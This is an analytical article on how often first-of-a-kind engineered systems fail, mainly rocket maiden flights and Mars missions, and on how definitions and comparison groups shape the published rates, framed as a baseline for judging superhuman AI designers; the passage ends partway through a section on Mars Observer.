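# How often first-of-a-kind engineering fails, and whether superhuman designers would do better

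## First attempts, failure and comparison groups

A first-of-a-kind system is the first full-scale example of a design, or of a design pushed well beyond earlier ones. Examples include a new rocket on its first launch, a bridge with a far longer span than its predecessors, and the first commercial plant to run a new chemical process. Such systems often enter an untested regime, meaning operating conditions in which nobody has yet run a similar system, such as a new size, load, speed, environment or combination of parts. Engineers can learn some of how the system will behave in that regime from calculations and component tests, but they have to learn the rest from its first real use.

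Published estimates of how often first-of-a-kind systems built by expert teams fail at first use vary widely. For rockets alone, they range from about one in ten to about one in two. Part of the spread reflects real differences between fields and teams, and part comes from choices about what counts as new, what counts as failure, and which attempts to include. Any estimate of how much a superhuman designer, meaning an AI system better than the best human teams at engineering design and analysis, would improve on human first attempts has to start from how often those attempts fail.

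A system fails if it is lost or cannot do its main job. A system that works, but late, over budget or below its designed output, has a shortfall. The two can be hard to tell apart. A process plant running at a third of its designed output still makes its product, but if the owner then shuts it permanently, most people would say it failed.

### What counts as new

Few new systems are entirely new. The US National Energy Technology Laboratory's *Technology Learning Curve (FOAK to NOAK)* (2012) notes that even first-of-a-kind power plants consist mostly of proven components. It classes a plant with a well-proven core technology as first-of-a-kind if the plant adds a large, new, critical subsystem, because fitting the parts together may cause trouble. It also counts each supplier's experience separately, because rivals don't share what they learned in enough detail to help. A company's second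 coal gasification plant therefore counts as its second, however many its rivals have built. For nuclear reactors, Idaho National Laboratory (2024) reserves the first-of-a-kind label for the first demonstration plant and puts the next one in a category between first and mature.

A new rocket's estimated risk of failure can depend on how much of it has flown before. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (2018), by Cross and Vesely of NASA, estimates the risk for an imaginary two-stage rocket from the early flight records of experienced American developers. With no credit for earlier flights, the two upper-stage engines have about a 4% chance of causing a failure on the first launch. If they have already flown successfully on other rockets, Cross and Vesely credit them with five flights' worth of experience, and the chance drops to about 0.5%.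 The three first-stage engines are a new design, so they get no credit and their risk stays at 2.9%. Crediting the upper-stage engines and some other proven parts lowers the estimate for the whole rocket from 13.4% to 9.0%. The size of the credit is the analysts' judgement, so these differences are not measured. A list of maiden flights would not distinguish the two versions, since it would count each as one new vehicle.

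The failure rate therefore depends on which rockets a count treats as new. The Space Review's *First flight facts*, an analysis of launches since 1980, counts only rockets that do not derive directly from an existing one, and finds that 14 of 29 failed on their first flight. Cross and Vesely also count existing models with a significant change, such as a new engine or a different set of strap-on boosters, and find 15 failures in 151 launches. Their count also includes second flights, and covers only developers with at least five earlier successes. But even the experienced companies in The Space Review's count lost about a third of their first flights, more than three times the rate Cross and Vesely found. The most likely reason for this difference is that the larger list includes dozens of variants of the long-serving Atlas and Delta rockets.

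US regulators have to decide when a change to a rocket makes its old flight record irrelevant. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches, and under its draft guidance, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a rocket can keep its record after a new joint design or a refined guidance algorithm. If a stage changes size, the FAA may discard the record or give it a weight between 0 and 1. It may do the same if a rocket combines stages and a guidance system that have all flown before, but never together.

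### What counts as failure

The Space Review counts a launch as a mission failure whether the rocket explodes on the pad or leaves a working satellite in a slightly poor orbit. By that standard, about 6% of all launches since 1980 failed, and only about half of those never reached any orbit. The FAA defines failure differently because it is concerned with the safety of people under the flight path. It doesn't count a launch as a failure if the satellite arrives in the right orbit but never switches on. If a rocket badly underperforms and reaches orbit only because its payload happened to be light, the FAA counts that as a failure, since a later flight with a heavier payload might crash.

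How failure is defined can affect the failure rate even in a tiny sample. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) lists 13 failures in 29 early launches from 1980 to 2002, while The Space Review lists 14 in what are apparently the same launches. A different standard for one borderline flight would explain the gap, and that one flight changes the rate by more than three percentage points.

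Some people who count launch failures have tried grading launches instead of recording only success or failure. In *Launch Vehicle Statistics* (2012), in Jonathan's Space Report, Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who keeps a public catalogue of launches, proposed fractional scores: 1.00 for full success, 0.75 for a usable orbit that is off target, 0.40 for an unusable orbit, and 0.25 if the payload never separates. These scores are more informative, but calculating a failure rate still requires a cut-off. McDowell counts 0.75 and below as failure, and concedes that one could argue for a lower cut-off.

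Verdicts can also change well after the event. In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts for the first time. It lost several thrusters and briefly lost full control as it neared the International Space Station, then docked, and NASA later brought it home empty. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026), NASA did not at first classify the flight as a mishap, although the costs were more than a hundred times the $2 million threshold for the most serious class. NASA put it in that class in February 2026. The flight is hard to count as a success because Starliner's main job included bringing its two astronauts back.

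### Which attempts to include

The set of past attempts behind a failure rate is its comparison group, also called a reference class. In *Our rockets always blow up* (2006), Day counted 25 successes, two partial successes and 21 failures among the first orbital attempts of each rocket family, going back to Sputnik. The Space Review's analysis starts in 1980, on the grounds that essentially nobody knew how to build a space rocket in the earliest years. The starting date can change the failure rate a lot. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) puts losses among brand-new rockets at half since 1990, but at three in ten since 2000.

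Failure rates also depend on less visible decisions about which launches to count. Slingshot's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* (2025) reports eight failures in 259 orbital attempts for 2024, excluding four flights of SpaceX's Starship because they were suborbital. The FAA's 2005 guide defines a flight as starting at liftoff, so a rocket that explodes before then does not enter the flight record.

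Narrowing the comparison group until it closely resembles the project at hand leaves few attempts to count. The FAA's draft guidance uses the example of the first two flights of new rockets by new operators, of which 19 in 67 failed. It then splits these flights according to whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was brand new. The three resulting groups had 10 failures in 14 flights, 4 in 27 and 5 in 26. To check whether the groups' failure rates really differ, the draft treats each group's true rate as unknown and draws a curve of its plausible values, a beta distribution with parameters *r* + 0.5 and *s* + 0.5 for *r* failures and *s* successes. The curve for the worst group barely overlaps the others. The other two curves overlap so heavily that the data give no reason to keep those groups separate.

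Lists of famous disasters have a more basic flaw, which is that they leave out the successes. Day wrote to correct the belief that most new rockets crash on their debut. Day's table lists more successes than failures, though with 21 failures it is easy to see where the belief comes from. Accounts of bridges are skewed in the same way, because a bridge that stands prompts no inquiry and few books. A collection of disasters can teach a great deal about how designs go wrong, but calculating a failure rate also requires counting the designs that held.

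### Estimates, faults and causes

Engineers can also estimate the chance of failure before anything flies. Probabilistic risk assessment, a method for complex systems that NASA describes in a guide for its managers, builds the estimate from the probabilities of individual part failures and other events. If each of three engines has a 0.985% chance of causing a failure, and the engines fail independently, the chance that at least one causes a failure is 1 − (1 − 0.00985)³, or about 2.9%. The analyst repeats this for separation, steering, electronics and so on, and combines the results.

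Such estimates are usually too low for early flights. Cross and Vesely explain that the estimates typically describe a mature vehicle, whose builders have already found and removed many of the errors in design, quality control and installation. Those errors are still present on a first flight, and a single mistake may affect several parts at once, which violates the assumption that parts fail independently. The chance of failure on an average rocket's first flight can be ten times the estimate for the same rocket once mature.

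A flaw of this sort is a latent fault, which is present in the design or the build before first use but which nobody has noticed. Electropedia's *latent fault* (2024), an entry in the international electrical engineering vocabulary, defines the term more broadly as any fault that has not become apparent, and adds that maintenance or a failure may eventually reveal it. Testing can also reveal a latent fault. In August 2021, a countdown check for Starliner's second uncrewed test flight found 13 of 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut. The discovery delayed the launch by many months, which is a shortfall but a much better outcome than finding the valves stuck in orbit.

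The failure rate falls from one use to the next as engineers find and correct faults. The Aerospace Corporation (2019), which predicts launch success for American national security missions, calls this reliability growth and ranks it among the most significant factors in its launch data. In Cross and Vesely's worked example, the estimated failure rate drops from 13.4% before any flight to 7.0% after one success and 1.3% after ten. Real records can exaggerate the learning because the worst performers drop out. New firms look better by their third launch, but according to The Space Review, this may be as much because many firms did not survive their second as because the others learned from it.

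Correcting a fault depends on finding the right cause. The proximate cause is the event that directly produced the failure, and the root cause is the earlier error or omission that allowed it. On Starliner's first uncrewed flight, in 2019, the proximate cause was a mission clock error that kept the software from timing the burn that should have put the capsule in its planned orbit. According to NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, the inquiries after the uncrewed flights often stopped at the proximate cause or accepted a problem as unexplained (NASASpaceflight, 2026). Thrusters failed on both uncrewed missions and again with a crew aboard.

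The later investigation found root causes in the organisations. NASA's hands-off management left it without the knowledge to certify the capsule, Boeing's design let the propulsion system run outside its qualification limits, in effectively untested conditions, and the wish to keep two companies flying crews influenced decisions about risk. Investigators identified these causes while engineers were still working out why the thrusters failed. How far back to trace a failure is partly a matter of judgement, since investigators can usually find an earlier omission that led to the one they are examining.

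### Failures that teams accept and failures that they suffer

Up to a point, a team can choose its failure rate. The FAA's draft contrasts a "fail fast, fail forward" style of development, which has more failures on early flights, with the traditional approach of US government programmes, in which the developer tries to remove weaknesses before launch. A company with another cheap rocket on the production line and nobody aboard may learn faster by flying, and it accepts a high failure rate because it can try again. A team with a single spacecraft, or with passengers, has to learn what it can from analysis and ground tests, though the system may still fail. The failure rate of a company that can keep trying is therefore weak evidence of how well careful engineers can do.

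Official rules already make part of this distinction. Under a safety rule at its Johnson Space Center, NASA (2023) does not treat the failure of a test object as a mishap if the team expected the test to cause it. The FAA's draft lets an operator disregard a test failure if the team meant to test to destruction and the result matched the analysis made beforehand. Both rules depend on what the team expected before the test, which makes it harder for a company to claim after an explosion that it was planned.

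Many cases fall in between. A team willing to lose a rocket usually still hopes it will work, and may lose it to a fault that an ordinary ground test would have caught. Teams that suffer a failure have not always done everything they could to prevent it. Boeing and NASA had strong reasons to avoid trouble with Starliner, which had two people aboard, yet investigators found inadequate testing and incomplete fixes. Some suffered failures were avoidable with the knowledge and tools the team already had, and how much a better designer could gain depends a good deal on what share of suffered failures these make up.

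The evidence is uneven across fields. Counts of attempts give failure rates for rockets and space probes, but only for the group that someone chose to count. The evidence on bridges is mostly case histories, which explain how failures happened but leave out the designs that stood. There are enough process plants and reactors to compare projects statistically. These comparisons can relate newness to delay, cost and lost output, but they don't always establish what caused what. Accident investigations examine causes in more detail, with the benefit of hindsight. First trials of designs made by AI show what existing systems can do on the objects people have asked them to design. Extending those results to a superhuman designer of rockets or reactors relies on argument, because nobody has yet observed one at work.

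## Maiden flights of rockets

Orbital rockets have the fullest record of first attempts of any large engineered system, because launches are hard to hide and usually end in a clear result. Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*, an article on the loss of the small German rocket Spectrum in March 2025, uses the Seradata launch database to list new rockets that first flew in 2010 or later. Of 40 first flights, 18 (45%) failed. Slingshot put the failure rate for all orbital launches, by old and new rockets together, at 3% in 2024 and 6% in 2023.

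The count has some weaknesses. The table names only 39 rockets although its totals refer to 40, so one successful debut is missing. It lists Ariane 6 as a failure, though the rocket delivered nine of its 11 payloads before its upper stage failed to restart. Counting it as a success would lower the failure rate to about 43%. The failures also include KAIROS, a small Japanese rocket destroyed after five seconds by its automatic safety system in response to a minor deviation.

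Twelve more new rockets made their first flights between April 2025 and 5 December 2026. Four failed: Eris from Australia, HANBIT-Nano from South Korea, and Ceres-2 and Tianlong-3 from China. The eight successes were Russia's Soyuz-5, India's Vikram-1 and six Chinese rockets (Zhuque-3, Long March 12A, Kinetica 2, Long March 12B, Long March 10B and Pallas-1). Zhuque-3 and Long March 12A each lost a booster during an attempted landing, but they reached orbit, their main goal. That brings the total to 22 failures in 52 first flights, or 42%. A stricter count would exclude Soyuz-5, whose test flight was apparently suborbital, and might treat the Long March 12A and 12B as versions of the Long March 12. Without those three, the rate would be 22 in 49, or 45% again.

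With so few flights, luck alone could move the failure rate a good deal. The beta-distribution method in the FAA draft guidance estimates this uncertainty. It adds half to each count (a Jeffreys prior), so 18 failures and 22 successes give a distribution with parameters 18.5 and 22.5. The mean is 18.5/41, or 45.1%, and the standard deviation is √(0.451 × 0.549 / 42), or 7.7 percentage points. The middle 95% runs from roughly 30% to 60%. The longer record of 22 failures in 52 flights narrows this range only a little, to about 30% to 56%.

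A range that wide makes trends hard to see. In 2013 Seradata counted three losses in ten maiden flights since 2000 and took this as a sign that such flights were becoming more reliable. By the same method, that count is compatible with a true loss rate of about 9% to 61%. The later figure of 45% suggests that the improvement was luck or came from a decade in which few new companies were launching.

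### The flights that follow

Failures become less common after the first flight. The table below covers the newer list, the 12 rockets on it that had completed five flights, and Seradata's earlier list for 1990 to 2013.

| Flight | New rockets since 2010 | Those with five flights | New rockets, 1990–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 40 (45%) | 4 of 12 | 11 of 22 (50%) |
| Second | 7 of 26 (27%) | 1 of 12 | 6 of 20 (30%) |
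| Third | 1 of 18 (6%) | 0 of 12 | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| Fourth | 2 of 13 (15%) | 2 of 12 | 2 of 13 (15%) |
| Fifth | 0 of 12 (0%) | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 (8%) |

The number of rockets shrinks from row to row, and those that drop out are not a random sample. RS-1, Terran 1, Spark and Zhuque-1 each failed once and had no second flight on the list. Others, such as New Glenn, were too new in early 2025 to have flown again. The list is also incomplete for at least one rocket, the Long March 5. Its record stops at its failed second flight, although it was still flying in 2026.

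Slingshot gives an overall failure rate of 11.7% for the first five flights, but this covers only the 12 rockets that reached a fifth flight, which had 7 failures in 60 launches. Counting every early flight on the list gives 28 failures in 109, or 26%. The same calculation for 1990 to 2013 gives 22 in 82, or 27%, so the two periods look similar.

Even among the 12 rockets that reached a fifth flight, failures fell from four on the first flight to one on the second. Learning probably explains some of that drop. But a rocket that fails twice in a row is less likely to reach a fifth flight, and Firefly's Alpha is the only rocket on the list that failed its first two. The list would therefore include few second-flight failures even if nobody had learned anything.

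The low figures for later flights also fit recent results poorly. In 2026 KAIROS and New Glenn failed on their third flights, and the American rocket Vulcan failed on its fifth. Five of the eight orbital launches that failed worldwide in 2026 up to 5 December were among a rocket's first five flights, although most of the 286 launches in that period used rockets with long records.

### Why the published rates differ

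Cross and Vesely count 15 failures in 151 early flights and give a 90% range of 1 in 16 to 1 in 7 for the failure rate. The top of that range, about 14%, is far below the 30% at the bottom of the range for the newer list. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Most of it comes from differences in whose flights are on each list and what counts as new in each.

The largest difference directly visible in the counts is between new and experienced developers. In its 2005 guide, the FAA reports that developers who had never launched successfully failed in 8 of 11 debuts (73%) between 1980 and 2002, while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18 (28%). The Space Review gives 73% and 33% for what seem to be the same launches, so the one flight on which the two counts differ was probably an experienced developer's.

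The newer list divides in nearly the same way. Of its 39 named rockets, 15 came from developers that had not yet reached orbit with another rocket, and about 11 of those failed (73%). About 7 of the other 24 failed (29%). A few developers are hard to classify, and moving one or two would change the percentages noticeably. Still, neither group's failure rate has visibly improved, even though engineers had far better simulation software in the 2010s than in the 1980s.

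The experienced developers' seven failures include Japan's H3, India's SSLV and Ariane 6, which was built by Europe's main rocket company. The newcomers' successes include Blue Origin's New Glenn and China's Gravity-1. Of the twelve rockets that have debuted since April 2025, two of the three from newcomers failed, as did two of the nine from experienced developers. Much of the recent run of successes therefore comes from Chinese companies and state institutes that are now on their second or later rocket.

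New engines seem to add to the risk, though the evidence doesn't isolate their effect. The FAA draft counts 19 failures in 67 flights by "new operators", or 28%. That is far below the older figure of 73% for beginners, but some of these operators had built rockets before. The draft's riskiest group failed 71% of the time, close to the figure for beginners, while the other two groups together lost 9 of 53, or 17%. The riskiest group presumably consists of first-time builders with new engines, in which case the effect of the engines can't be separated from that of inexperience. The data may also be incomplete, because the draft presents them as a worked example of a statistical method.

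A rocket's size may also affect its reliability. The Aerospace Corporation makes separate predictions for small, medium and heavy rockets, because medium ones such as the Atlas V and Falcon 9 have been the most reliable. The effect of size probably overlaps with that of experience, since new companies tend to start with small rockets.

Adding second flights to first flights lowers the failure rate modestly. Cross and Vesely pooled the two because their histories looked similar and the larger sample was useful. On the newer list, pooling lowers the overall rate from 45% to 38% and the rate for experienced developers from 29% to 25%. The Space Review found that experienced companies did slightly worse on their second flights (38%) than on their first (33%), though this may be due to chance in a small sample.

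The rest of the gap, from 25% to 10%, comes mainly from the Atlas and Delta variants, which make up more than half of the 80-odd vehicles in Cross and Vesely's list. The list is also entirely American, and other countries' long-run records have been weaker. In *Space vehicle reliability assessment for selected medium space powers*, Norris, Bettinger and Grile (2025) count 51 failures in 538 launches by France, India, Israel, Japan and South Korea up to 2023. That is a failure rate of 9.5% across early and later flights together, about the same as the experienced Americans' rate for early flights alone.

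| Flights counted | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First flights by new developers, 1980–2002 | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| First two flights by the riskiest new operators | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| First flights of new rockets since 2010 | 18 of 40 | 45% |
| The same list, experienced developers only | 7 of 24 | 29% |
| The same developers, with second flights added | 11 of 44 | 25% |
| First two flights by experienced US developers, variants included | 15 of 151 | 10% |

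Counting variants separately can also make the record look worse. Smith (2026) notes in *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails* that the Delta IV Medium had no failures in 29 launches, while the Delta IV Heavy had one in 16, on its first flight, which left its payloads in too low an orbit. A count by rocket family misses this failure and records the Delta IV's debut as a success. Vulcan's loss in November 2026 came on the rocket's fifth flight, but its first with six strap-on boosters, so under Cross and Vesely's rule it was a failed maiden flight by a very experienced company.

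Both ways of counting are valid. The 10% figure is relevant to a customer buying a launch on a slightly modified Atlas. For a mostly new design, the relevant failure rate is closer to 30% for experienced teams and perhaps 70% for beginners.

The longer history gives a similar overall failure rate, but again some of the rockets were not entirely new. In Day's count, which begins with Sputnik, 44% or 48% of first flights failed, depending on how the two partial successes are counted. Hill (2006) replied in *First flight success isn't the whole story* that more than a third of the 25 successful rockets had close relatives that had already flown. The Atlas B reached orbit on its first attempt, but its forerunner, the Atlas A missile, did not fly successfully until its third. The Jupiter C, which launched the first American satellite, was derived from the Redstone missile, which had already had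 failures.

Hill's point is good, and he probably understates it, since he didn't mark some other converted missiles, such as Rockot. But he checked only the successes. The failures also include rockets derived from ones that had already flown, such as Thor Able, which used a Thor missile as its first stage, and the Delta III, which was developed from the Delta II. Showing that such a heritage helps would require sorting the successes and failures by the same rule.

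### Estimating the first flight from its parts

A new rocket with four engines and one with ten have different chances of failing, so a single average doesn't fit both. Cross and Vesely therefore sorted their 15 failures by the part or event that caused them. For each kind, they divided the number of failures by the number of such parts that had flown. They then applied these rates to their imaginary two-stage rocket, which has three first-stage engines, two solid boosters and two upper-stage engines.

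| Part or event | Past failures | Rate for each | Number on the rocket | Chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics (electronics and software) | 2 of 151 | 1.32% | 1 | 1.32% |
| First-stage liquid engines | 2 of 203 | 0.99% | 3 | 2.93% |
| Solid motors | 1 of 161 | 0.62% | 2 | 1.24% |
| Upper-stage liquid engines | 3 of 148 | 2.03% | 2 | 4.02% |
| Stage separation | 3 of 220 | 1.36% | 1 | 1.36% |
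| Fairing separation | 3 of 149 | 2.01% | 1 | 2.01% |
| Thrust vector control (steering) | 1 of 512 | 0.20% | 7 | 1.36% |

The rocket works only if all seven kinds of part work. Multiplying their chances of success gives 86.6%, which leaves a 13.4% chance of failure. Adding up the last column would give 14.2%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts launches in which two kinds of part fail. The result is above the 10% average because this rocket has more engines than most.

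Separating the stages and dropping the fairing, the shell that protects the satellite, caused six of the 15 failures. These events last a few seconds and are hard to reproduce on the ground. The rates for individual kinds of part are uncertain. The rate for solid motors, for example, is based on a single failure, and one more would have doubled it. Any kind of part that never failed in these 151 flights adds nothing to the estimate, even though it could still fail.

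Cross and Vesely's estimate of the risk of failure falls from 13.4% to 1.3% over ten successful flights, and most of the fall comes early. The first success halves the risk, which then drops to 4.8% after two flights, 3.6% after three, 2.4% after five and 1.6% after eight. They describe the estimates as "based on no failures occurring", so the curve isn't a measured learning rate. The formula 0.147 / (*n* + 1.09), where *n* is the number of flights without a failure, fits their numbers almost exactly. In effect, the historical record counts for about as much as one flight of the new rocket, so each success lowers the estimate quickly.

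Under other assumptions, the estimated risk falls much more slowly. For a rocket that has succeeded on all eight of its launches, the FAA's 2005 guide puts the risk on the ninth at 9%, compared with 1.6% on Cross and Vesely's curve. The guide's figure is higher mainly because it starts without a favourable record for the developer and then leans towards caution, since the guide is meant to protect people on the ground. In 2000 the FAA had proposed an even blunter rule, which assigned every new rocket a 31% risk for its first 15 flights and 10% for the next 15.

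Actual records are closer to the cautious side. The Space Review found that the average failure rate of new rockets stayed at 12% or higher for at least their first eight launches. That average includes rockets that had already failed, so it doesn't refute a 1.6% estimate for a rocket that has never failed. But it does mean that a project that hasn't yet launched a rocket should not expect its failure rate to fall to 1.6% by the ninth launch.

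The same curve can be used to estimate how much better preparation could reduce the risk. Cross and Vesely propose that a programme of checks and tests that finds and corrects every latent fault before launch should count as ten flights' experience. The first flight would then carry a risk of 1.3%, a tenfold improvement. For a less thorough programme, an analyst picks a value between zero and ten flights' credit. To combine this with a conventional risk assessment, they use *p* = (1 − *f*)*p*₀ + *f* *p*ₑ, where *p*₀ is the risk for a mature rocket, *p*ₑ is the historical risk for early flights, and *f* falls from 1 to 0 as preparation improves. An upper-stage engine with five flights' credit gets an *f* of 0.12.

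This is a sensible way to organise a judgement, but it assumes how many flights preparation is worth, which is the hardest part of the problem. The paper doesn't show that any preparation programme has ever been worth ten flights. It also warns that rockets with new technology may fail in ways nobody has seen before, and a list of past failures doesn't help set the credit for preparing against those.

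### Flying early and testing longer

SpaceX lost its first three Falcon 1 rockets between March 2006 and August 2008, each for a different reason, and reached orbit with the fourth. On the first flight, a corroded nut let fuel leak, and the fuel caught fire. On the second, liquid sloshing in the upper stage's tank sent the stage out of control. On the third, the first stage hit the second stage just after separation because a new version of the engine kept producing a little thrust after shutdown.

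SpaceX had run that engine on the ground without seeing the problem. The leftover thrust was so weak that the surrounding air masked it at sea level, and it mattered only in near-vacuum. After the first loss, Hill made the general point that much of a rocket can't be tested together until it leaves the ground. But of the other two faults, better materials could have prevented the first, and more analysis might well have caught the second, since engineers had known about sloshing for decades.

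The company's next rocket, the Falcon 9, succeeded on its first flight in 2010. In a list of debuts, that flight counts as a success by an experienced developer, and the three lost Falcon 1s appear in a separate row. Those losses were part of the development that led to the Falcon 9's success, much as earlier missile failures were for the Atlas B and Jupiter C.

Starship, SpaceX's much larger reusable rocket, has followed the same approach at far greater expense. SpaceX lost the rocket about four minutes into its first test flight, in April 2023, and lost both stages on the second. On the fourth, in June 2024, both stages made controlled descents into the sea. SpaceX introduced a redesigned upper stage in January 2025 and lost it on each of its first three flights, two of them during the climb. The next two flights, later that year, went well.

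A third version first flew in May 2026, on the twelfth test, and partly succeeded. Flight 13 mostly succeeded, and in September Flight 14 became the first to enter orbit. On Flight 15, in November, SpaceX caught the returning upper stage on the first attempt. The setback in 2025 supports Cross and Vesely's practice of treating a major variant as a new vehicle, since much of the earlier experience evidently did not carry over.

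Starship also shows a weakness in the counts. It isn't on the list of 40 because its early flights were suborbital. A list of first orbital attempts compiled now would count it as a success and omit its 13 previous flights.

Companies that fly early have an interest in describing their failures generously. After Spectrum fell into the sea about 30 seconds into its first flight, Slingshot reported the chief executive's claim that the launch had been "a great success" and called it "a tad unconvincing". The company learned from the flight, and Spectrum reached orbit in September 2026. Both the claim and the doubt are reasonable, but the rocket was meant to reach orbit, so a count of failures has to include its first flight.

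Several large rockets have succeeded on their first flight after long and costly preparation. The Saturn V succeeded in 1967, and the Space Shuttle in 1981 with two astronauts aboard. NASA's Space Launch System (SLS) succeeded in 2022 and carried a crew around the Moon on its second flight in April 2026. Vulcan, built by United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, succeeded in January 2024.

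These programmes also had failures, but mostly on test stands. A test version of the Saturn V's second stage burst on the ground in 1966, and the Shuttle's main engines suffered repeated damage in tests during the 1970s. The two approaches therefore differ partly in where their failures happen. A fault found on a stand can destroy an engine or a stage, but it doesn't count as a failure in the flight record.

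Falcon 1 cost roughly $90 million to develop, while NASA had spent more than $10 billion on the SLS before it flew, about six years later than first planned. The SLS also used engines and enlarged boosters from the Shuttle, which had already flown many times, and its builders had decades of experience. SpaceX in 2006 had a new team, a new engine and a small budget, so comparing the two rockets can't show which of these three differences mattered most.

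Choosing four successes also leaves out the well-funded programmes that failed. Seradata's older list counts the first two flights of both the Ariane 5 and the Delta III as failures, although Europe's space agency and Boeing had money and long experience. The Ariane 5's first flight failed because of software reused from the Ariane 4. The Soviet Union's N-1 Moon rocket, a contemporary of the Saturn V, failed on all four flights.

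The N-1 is probably the best evidence for the value of testing. Its designers were highly capable, having put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, but they never fired the complete first stage, with its 30 engines, on the ground before launching it. NASA did fire the Saturn V's complete first stage on the ground. The N-1 also had less money, which was largely why it had no test stand for the full stage, so even this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of testing from that of budget. But it does suggest that designers need the means to test as well as skill.

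A successful first flight is also weak evidence that a design is sound. By the FAA's method, a rocket that has succeeded on its only flight could plausibly have a failure rate anywhere from almost zero to about 85%. The Shuttle flew 24 times before a weakness in its booster joints, present from the start, destroyed Challenger in 1986.

Vulcan had problems sooner. Smith reports that nozzles on its strap-on boosters malfunctioned on the second and fourth flights, and that the core stage made up for the lost thrust both times. On the fifth flight, the boosters seemed to perform as planned, but Vulcan failed to put its 40 satellites into orbit. Wall (2026) reports in *ULA lost a Vulcan Centaur rocket 10 minutes after launch* that early evidence pointed to low performance from the first stage just after liftoff. If that holds up, the launch team saw nothing obviously wrong for most of the ten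 minutes after the problem began.

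## Planetary probes and Moon landers

A probe that survives launch still has to work for months in space, then enter orbit or land in conditions that nobody can fully reproduce on Earth. A mission usually has only one probe, and the next chance to try may be years away.

People often say that more than half of all missions to Mars fail. In 2003, The Space Review's *Why is Mars so hard?* reported 20 failures in 34 American and Russian missions, or 59%. Biswal and Annavarapu (2020), in *Mars Missions Failure Report Assortment*, found setbacks in 26 of 44 attempts, also 59%.

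The table below counts each launch once, up to 5 December 2026. A partial success did some of its main job, usually because an orbiter worked and its lander didn't. Two missions have no result yet because they are still on their way. NASA's ESCAPADE, a pair of small orbiters, launched in November 2025. Japan's MMX, which is meant to bring back samples from the Martian moon Phobos, launched on 20 October 2026 and should arrive in summer 2027, according to ESA's *MMX lifts off to Mars's moon Phobos* (2026).

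| Launched | Agency | Launches | Success | Partial success | Lost to the rocket | Probe failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1975 | Soviet Union | 15 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 1960–1975 | NASA | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1988–1999 | Soviet Union, Russia | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1988–1999 | NASA | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1988–1999 | Japan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2000–2020 | NASA | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2000–2020 | Europe | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
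| 2000–2020 | Russia | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2000–2020 | India, UAE, China | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 47 | 20 | 6 | 10 | 11 |

Of the 47 launches, 21 (45%) failed outright. The failure rate exceeds one half only if the six partial successes also count as failures, which raises the total to 27 (57%). The Soviet Union and Russia had 15 of the 21 outright failures, in 19 launches. Everyone else had 6 outright failures in 28 launches (21%), or 8 (29%) counting partial successes as failures.

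Rockets caused nearly half of the failures, most recently in 1996. Of the 37 probes whose rockets worked, 11 failed (30%). Seven of those 11 were Soviet or Russian. The other agencies lost 4 of their 26 probes (15%).

It isn't always clear whether the rocket or the probe failed. In 1971 someone set the ignition timer on a Soviet upper stage to 1.5 years instead of 1.5 hours, which stranded the probe Kosmos 419 in Earth orbit. The table lists this as a rocket failure. Russia's Fobos-Grunt was also stranded in Earth orbit, in 2011. The Planetary Society's *Every mission to Mars ever* attributes this to a rocket failure, but Biswal and Annavarapu report that the launcher worked and that the probe's engine never fired because its computers kept restarting. The table follows their account and lists it as a probe failure.

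### Why the record improved

Some of the Soviet losses had little to do with the difficulty of reaching Mars. While assembling four probes for 1973, engineers found that a transistor used throughout all of them had aluminium leads, which corroded, instead of the gold leads specified. According to The Space Review's *Planetary orbit insertion failures (part 2)*, the engineers estimated that each probe had about a 50% chance of losing a vital system before arrival. They had no time to replace the parts and launched all four anyway. Three failed, and the fourth worked only briefly in orbit.

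The same basic design became more reliable as engineers corrected its faults, and it later flew the successful Venera missions to Venus. The Soviet Union lost those gains when it switched to a new design in 1988. Both of the first two craft broke down, one on the way to Mars and one in orbit there.

Since 2000, 1 of 15 launches has failed outright, compared with 20 of 32 before. Excluding Soviet and Russian missions, failures fell from 6 of 14 to none of 14, a split that chance alone would produce about one time in 60. But if Europe's two partial successes, which lost their landers, count as failures, the change is from 6 of 14 to 2 of 14, and chance would produce a split like that about one time in five. The evidence for an improvement outside Russia is therefore decent, but it depends on how one counts those two missions.

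Newer missions have also reused more of earlier designs. NASA's Phoenix was a refurbished lander from a cancelled 2001 mission, InSight reused much of the Phoenix design, and Perseverance reused Curiosity's landing system. First missions by new agencies are a better guide to first attempts. The Soviet Union, NASA and Japan all lost their first Mars probes, while Europe, India, the United Arab Emirates and China all put theirs into orbit, not counting a small Chinese orbiter lost aboard Fobos-Grunt. The later four could draw on decades of published results, proven rockets and, in several cases, the tracking stations or engineers of agencies that had already sent probes to Mars.

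Landing on Mars remains harder than orbiting it for every agency except NASA. Nine of the ten NASA landers that reached Mars worked. Other agencies' landers have succeeded only once in seven attempts, when China's Tianwen-1 landed in 2021. The six failures include the Soviet Mars 3, which touched down softly in 1971 and went silent about 20 seconds after it began transmitting.

### Three losses in detail

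In September 1992, NASA launched Mars Observer, its first Mars mission since Viking in 1975. To save money, NASA adapted the body of a communications satellite and borrowed other systems from weather satellites. The spacecraft was lost, and writers on the dangers of advanced AI have since used the loss as an analogy.

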